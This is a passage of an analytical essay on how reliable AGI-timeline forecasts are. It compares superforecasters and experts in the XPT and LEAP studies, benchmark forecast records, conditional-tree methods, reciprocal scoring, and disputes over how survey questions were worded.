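The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, some running to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result doesn't settle the question, because it compares short-term accuracy with long-term beliefs, and nobody knows the long-run outcomes. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 10%. If the best forecasters all say 10%, while half of the worst say 1% and the other half say 19%, both groups average 10%. Accuracy then has no correlation with belief, even though the best forecasters know more. Detecting that kind of skill would require checking whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the question either, since good short-term forecasters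 could all share the same mistake about the long term.

The result is also imprecise. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Luck in the accuracy scores pulls any real correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would be measured as 0.14 and probably be missed.

The 38 questions had little to do with AGI. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a participant could score well without knowing much about AI. The beliefs compared with these scores were about catastrophes, and someone may expect AGI soon without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

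Still, because the correlations were near zero, the most accurate participants as a group gave roughly the same answer about long-run risk as all participants together.

Murphy and colleagues found something similar using only AI questions. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), they asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI, and had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public. The rank correlations between those scores and people's AI forecasts were weak on every question, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. The strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks. Less accurate people tended to expect faster progress on drug discovery, self-driving taxis and famous mathematics problems, but more accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI and wider use of AI companions, so neither group consistently expected more from AI.

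### Which way the errors ran on AI

Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
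| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected at almost everything. Multiplying the probabilities in each column as if they were independent would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts, at about 65 to 1. Counting all four as one surprise gives only about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio between the columns. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, so the experts' picture of AI was better, but it is hard to say by how much.

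The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

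In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI. Expecting little change suits short-term questions, so this habit may have helped superforecasters earn their record. People disagree about whether progress toward AGI will be slow, as it was for cheap hydrogen, or fast, as it was on the MATH benchmark, and the habit will help superforecasters forecast AGI only if it is slow.

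The same pattern had appeared in forecasting contests on AI benchmarks that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises them. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who drew on knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low, despite their general forecasting skill and the feedback they had received.

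The superforecasters in the XPT also gave later dates for AGI-like systems than the experts did. Their median date for "advanced AI" is 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

### How a bullish crowd did in 2025

Later evidence is less one-sided. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

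| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
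| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even someone who tripled the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion.

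The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate partly because of luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

This survey is a more direct test than the XPT because it compares accuracy on AI questions with beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. This difference is tiny, since scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap at least as large would appear by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled, so a year of benchmark results could not show which group was right about AGI.

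One reason is that hardly any real sceptics took part. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so the test mostly compared people who said 2028 with people who said 2035. Another reason, given by Epoch AI, is that someone can expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about AGI by decades, and much of the disagreement is about what benchmark progress means. Two people who disagree in this way could make the same correct forecasts of next year's scores.

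### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panels, which include leading computer scientists, economists and superforecasters, were much further off. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best model had passed both scores by September 2026.

The panel also forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure, but it did so by solving five problems in a set of only 15. According to a note below the post, four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they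 had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's total was only two more than those models had solved between them.

For software tasks, the panel used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below a given level. In the spring of 2026 the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed, so most of the progress the panel had expected by December had arrived by 8 May.

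Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that it had passed $100 billion by July. When Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public were furthest below the outcome, and AI experts were closer but still too low.

The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, show how hard it is to correct for this. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast what the METR measure, at a 50% success rate, would be at the end of the year. The record was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20. Cotra's median was higher, at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, called the January forecast much too conservative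 in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but on this evidence the January forecast was close and the February correction went much too far.

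### Should a reader move AGI dates forward?

In most of these records, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so their AGI dates may be too late as well. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years, and then learns that progress is twice as fast as they had assumed, might reasonably shorten that estimate to 10 years.

Past errors on AI questions count most against the AGI forecasts of people who have not adjusted to those errors. Superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance to a result that arrived three years later were using a poor model of AI progress, and any AGI date from the same model deserves little trust. Such errors are much weaker support for a general rule that adds years to AGI forecasts or subtracts them.

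In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, such as transcribing speech as well as a person or folding laundry. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper reporting the survey, suggested that the milestones due within ten years would later provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. Levermore scored the median forecasts in February 2023 and counted ten milestones reached, against about nine expected by then. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also concluded that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right".

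Levermore also tested the correction directly by recalculating the score as if the experts had expected everything sooner or later than they did.

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Each milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Each milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Each milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Each milestone 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

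A reader in 2016 who suspected the experts were too cautious and moved all their dates earlier would have made worse forecasts.

However, someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have answered 28% to every question and scored about 0.216, almost the same as the experts' 0.21. The experts' views on which milestones would come first therefore barely improved their score, although Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down may have hidden some of their knowledge. They expected progress to be slower than it was in text and coding and faster than it was in games and robotics, and these errors cancelled out.

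Those errors no longer look so balanced. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of generating and proving top mathematical theorems within 50 years, a milestone still unmet in 2023. Ten years after the survey, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This still surprised researchers. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

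Recent forecasts about language models, mathematics and programming have tended to expect too little progress, but it is less clear whether forecasts of AGI do the same. AI companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, and those tests need clear answers. Much of what AGI would have to do has neither a well-known test nor clear answers. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026. Someone who thinks AGI depends mainly on messy, unmeasured work can accept that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and still expect AGI to arrive late.

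Anyone who moves superforecasters' 2026 dates earlier because of what they said in 2022 may also be correcting an error that the superforecasters have already fixed. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Their median date for AGI is also slightly earlier than the experts'. The definitions and the experts differ from those of 2022, but on these questions superforecasters no longer expect less from AI than experts do.

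If forecasters' AGI dates had a steady error in one direction, they should mostly revise those dates in one direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows well-known forecasters, shows that the direction changed. During 2025, Todd was the only one to move to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A reader who had shifted the forecasts earlier by a fixed amount at the start of 2025 would have seen forecasters move theirs later that year.

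Nobody knows whether traders of AGI contracts share the superforecasters' caution. The 2025 survey and the LEAP panels drew different people, whose errors differed in size. Todd judges that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. The superforecasters' errors are no reason to raise Kalshi's 71% for an announcement of AGI before 2030, and that figure may need to come down if buyers there get their expectations from company leaders.

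The wording of a question can matter as much as any of this. Levermore quotes a finding from the 2016 survey that researchers gave a median of 40 years when asked when there would be an even chance of human-level AI, but a median probability of 30% when asked how likely it was within 40 years. Contracts use the second form. A reader who wants to correct for excessive caution would first have to decide which answer was too cautious.

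### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy at about three years and at about eight. Both measures will be of accuracy, which avoids the main weakness of the 2025 analysis. A correlation of 0.5 would be a good reason to listen to people with strong short-term records, at least for AGI contracts with deadlines a few years away. If enough questions resolve to measure it, a correlation near zero would be good evidence that short-term skill doesn't extend that far.

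Several of the questions are closely related to AGI, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of software and information services in the US economy, and labour-force participation in rich countries. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

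If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, for the same reason that an early No on an AGI contract is such weak evidence.

LEAP may provide an answer sooner. Murphy and colleagues plan to run a new survey every month for at least three years, with some questions that resolve quickly and others that run to 2040. They plan to check whether people who do well on the short-run questions hold different views on the long-run ones. All the questions are about AI or its effects, unlike most of the XPT's resolved questions. But until the long-run questions resolve, LEAP too can only compare short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs.

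## Can milestone results be turned into evidence about AGI dates?

A reader who can't tell whose AGI forecasts to trust might reason from events instead. If AI passes some difficult test in 2027, AGI by 2035 presumably becomes more likely, and milestone markets already price such tests. The law of total probability connects the price of the test to the price of AGI by 2035, but it also requires the probability of AGI by 2035 if AI passes the test and the probability if it doesn't, and no milestone market supplies either.

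### The missing numbers

Let M be a milestone, and AGI the event that an AGI contract pays on. Then

P(AGI) = P(M) × P(AGI | M) + P(not M) × P(AGI | not M).

P(AGI | M) is the chance of AGI by the contract's deadline if milestone M happens, and P(AGI | not M) is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose Ann and Ben both accept a market's 60% estimate for M. Ann thinks AGI is 50% likely with M and 20% likely without it, so she should put AGI at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. Ben thinks AGI is 40% likely with M and 35% likely without it, which also gives 38%. They agree on the price of both contracts, but the milestone's result would barely change Ben's AGI estimate.

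| Chance of AGI | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 38% | 38% |
| After M happens | 50% | 40% |
| After M fails to happen | 20% | 35% |
| Today, if the right price for M is 80% | 44% | 39% |

A good record on milestone markets is a reason to trust the 60% for P(M), but that helps fairly little here. Correcting a 20-point error in P(M) moves Ann's estimate by six points and Ben's by one. A 20-point error in P(AGI | M) matters more. If Ann should have said 30% instead of 50%, her AGI estimate should be 12 points lower, at 26%. Once M happens, P(M) no longer matters, and the price depends entirely on P(AGI | M), which nobody has checked.

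Prices can show what traders believe about the conditionals. If the AGI contract jumps from 38 to 50 cents when M happens, and there is no other news, traders' P(AGI | M) was 50%. An exchange could also measure this belief directly by selling an AGI contract that refunds everyone if M doesn't happen. But nobody could check the 50% until the AGI deadline, and then only against a single outcome, and P(AGI | not M) could never be checked because M happened.

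The formula works just as well if the link isn't causal. A record score might raise our estimate of the probability of AGI only because it shows how good current methods are.

### Finding milestones that matter

Ann's milestone is clearly more useful than Ben's, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for questions like it. The paper deals with the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, not the date of AGI. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that would greatly change it and had at least a 10% chance of happening by some nearer date, often 2030. They picked the best event, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and repeated the process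 for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The events and probabilities form a conditional tree, which branches at each event.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers shortened the list using their answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The same superforecasters and 11 experts then forecast the remaining questions more carefully, although each expert saw only a few.

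The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 100% and highest at 50%. Applied to AGI, the value of information of M is

H(P(AGI)) − [P(M) × H(P(AGI | M)) + P(not M) × H(P(AGI | not M))].

Dividing this by H(P(AGI)) gives the share of the initial uncertainty that M removes on average. In the example above, Ann's entropy falls from 0.664 to an average of 0.616, so M removes 7.2% of her uncertainty. For Ben, it removes 0.2%. Even in Ann's case, where the milestone result would move the AGI price by 12 or 18 points, nearly all of the uncertainty remains.

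For each question, the table shows the average share of uncertainty about extinction that each group expected the answer to remove. The two questions marked with an asterisk came from forecasting platforms.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
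| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high but safety work lags | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that is reliably safe ("aligned") | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet* | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
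| Human–machine intelligence parity* | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Superforecasters rated the interview questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular platform questions for the same year. That average depends heavily on a few answers. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of their money or voting, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. This answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

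The milestones would also rank differently if the target were AGI. The superforecasters thought that human–machine parity by 2040 would be almost no evidence about extinction, but it would be strong evidence about when AGI arrives. Someone would have to repeat the interviews to find the best milestones for AGI.

The experts' answers suggest a problem for milestone markets, though. They expected questions for 2050 and 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030. If AGI is similar, the questions that build a forecasting record fastest are also the least informative about the distant outcome. The superforecasters saw much less difference, expecting 1.5% from the later questions and 1.2% from the earlier ones.

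People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI of any kind. People who make similar forecasts of AI progress may also disagree in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP panelists who gave similar numbers often had very different reasons. Some attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues.

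### Are conditional forecasts any good?

McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Many of their forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers. For example, a 40% chance of a warning event and a 5% chance of extinction if it happens imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, so someone who gives those numbers can't also put extinction at 1%. The survey software checked for such inconsistencies and prompted people to revise their answers.

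Thinking through more conditionals may also change the answer. Seven of the superforecasters later gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of four events. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people accounted for the rise, and either the exercise or news in the months between could have changed their minds. The number of combinations also doubles with each added event, so ten milestones would have 1,024.

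Some of the 2030 questions will soon allow a partial check of the superforecasters' conditional estimates. The question on deep-learning revenue looks likely to resolve Yes, given how fast AI companies' sales have grown. The superforecasters expected a Yes to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.5 on average, so the researchers could ask them again and see whether it did. This would test whether the superforecasters change their estimates as they said they would, but those changes could still be wrong.

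A better test of skill would use pairs of milestones. Forecasters could estimate how likely a model is to reach a given score on computer tasks by December, both if a model reaches a given score in mathematics by June and if none does. With enough pairs, researchers could measure within a year how well calibrated these conditional forecasts are. Poor calibration would be a strong reason to distrust any AGI date built from milestones, though good calibration would not prove that the same people can judge P(AGI | M).

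### Scoring forecasters against each other

Conditional forecasts about AGI can't be checked against outcomes for years, so a tournament has to reward careful answers in some other way. It can use reciprocal scoring, as the XPT did for its long-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends a version in which the organiser splits people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

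This can reward guessing what is popular. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, the others can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

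Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. An outcome group competed for prizes based on the actual results, and a panel group for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the controls. When the researchers scored the full range of each person's forecast instead of the middle value, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the controls.

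This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. It is weaker evidence for AGI questions, partly because the forecasts ran for less than four weeks. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to match reality. On a question about 2100, each team would be trying to match another team that also had no outcome to be scored against.

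The paper's second study is closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies, and won prizes for matching the other team. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median of their pooled forecasts for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Because the prizes rewarded matching, an accurate forecaster would have earned less than one who shared the group's optimism.

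Suppose two teams would both put AGI by 2035 at 30%, when the evidence supports 50%. A forecaster who says 30% matches the other team and gets a perfect score, while one who says 50% has a squared error of 0.04. A forecaster who cares equally about the truth and the prize, and who knows what the other team will say, should answer 40%. After the Covid-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

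The same problem affects private knowledge. A trader who knows something that others don't can profit from it, but reciprocal scoring penalises anyone who uses information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Sharing works for published articles, but not for an unusual insight about AI that takes years of research to appreciate.

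Reciprocal scoring could still help with conditional forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes using it both to forecast distant scenarios and to judge how informative questions are. Forecasters could earn prizes for predicting another team's P(AGI | M). This would at least discourage careless answers, but it would not show whether both teams were making the same mistake.

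### Letting a panel decide whether AGI exists

An organiser can score forecasts against a panel's later judgement instead of against other current forecasts. For LEAP's 2026 question on AGI, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

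The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065.

The 2050 figure implies a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, because it applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These numbers are rough because the calculation combines the medians of two separate answers as if they were one person's view.

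A panel vote is much easier to score than "AGI exists", and harder for a company to influence than its own announcement. But forecasters then have to predict the panel as well as the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI by 2030, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 10% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. The right answer to the panel question is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, nearly three times the forecaster's probability of AGI. If that probability were 40%, the answer would be 42%, so the distortion matters most for early dates. A panel that is slow to recognise AGI would lower the answer. For a question that runs to 2100, forecasters may also have to predict the votes of panel members who haven't been recruited yet.

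### The dispute over LEAP's wording

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of panelists' opinions gets mixed up with a forecast of AI progress. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and a footnote called it the probability that panelists would choose that scenario.

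titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are three different questions. The first is about AI, the second about the panel's most common choice, and the one that people actually answered is about a share of votes. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average share, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%. Neither is 23%.

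Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The published 23% could therefore be an average of answers from people who understood the question differently.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened and that a vote gives forecasters something to be scored on. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. titotal proposed asking people directly what they believe, then adding separate questions about the panel that can be scored.

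The corrected description still doesn't show what respondents meant. Another critic on the forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because it included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. Respondents who expected less progress still had to choose one of the three scenarios, and the scenarios may have raised their expectations.

Respondents to the 2026 AGI question give the probability of a majority, which avoids the confusion over shares. But they aren't separately asked whether AGI will exist, so a reader can't tell how much of their answer reflects their expectations about AI and how much reflects those about the panel.

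### Why did AGI dates stay distant when milestones fell early?

Like the FrontierMath scores, AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 came well ahead of LEAP's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. It seems odd that the same panel puts AGI around 2050.

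LEAP's AGI survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the Millennium Prize solution, so its forecasts could not reflect that result. There is also no earlier LEAP median for the AGI date to compare them with. That spring survey was the first in which LEAP repeated an earlier question, and the repeated question was about AI's impact on society.

Panelists' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose slightly over nine months. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of panelists stayed within one point of their first answer.

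Whether that is too little depends on the conditionals. Suppose forecasters gave a milestone only a 10% chance and it happened. With Ann's conditionals, their probability of AGI should rise from 23% to 50%. With Ben's, it should rise only from 35.5% to 40%. A small change after a big surprise can mean that forecasters are slow to update, or that they never thought the milestone had much to do with AGI.

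Schubert (2026) argues for something close to the first reading in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Schubert thinks benchmarks and revenue have risen so fast that people who expect very long timelines now have to explain why the trends would break. Schubert gives less weight to expert surveys, partly because respondents may not have fully absorbed the scenarios they were asked about. In another survey by the institute, economists imagined a scenario in which, by 2030, AI would outperform the best people in research, programming and leadership and do nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 61% to 55%.

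Those forecasts are conditional, and if Schubert is right about them, their weak point is the link from capabilities to consequences. But the economists may expect regulation, slow adoption or physical shortages to limit growth. A commenter noted that a six-point fall in labour-force participation would be large by historical standards, because the rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s.

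LEAP's definition of AGI strongly supports the second reading. It requires AI to succeed in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one in which AI succeeds. Famous benchmarks mostly track mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. In reply to Schubert's essay, one critic argued that rising revenue is equally compatible with a bubble or with useful AI that doesn't lead to AGI.

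LEAP's median forecasts suggest that experts and superforecasters both expect AGI about 20 years after AI can handle eight-hour software tasks. If that gap is right, reaching a milestone two years early brings AGI forward by about two years, a small change to a forecast of around 2050. But no milestone result has tested whether the gap is right.

In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates had moved about two years later over the previous year, even though AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad during that year. Slow updating can't explain why the dates moved later. The forecasters may have already expected the mathematics results and so had little to update on, or they may have given more weight to disappointing news elsewhere.

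The evidence for slow updating is therefore good for the milestones, where forecasts were repeatedly too low, but much weaker for AGI dates. Forecasters could separate the two explanations by stating their conditional forecasts in advance. Before the next large benchmark result, LEAP could ask each panelist for the chance of AGI by 2040 if a model passes a given score and if none does, then ask for the chance of AGI by 2040 again after the result. A panelist who had said 50% with the milestone and 20% without it, but still said 25% after it happened, would have to explain what else had changed.
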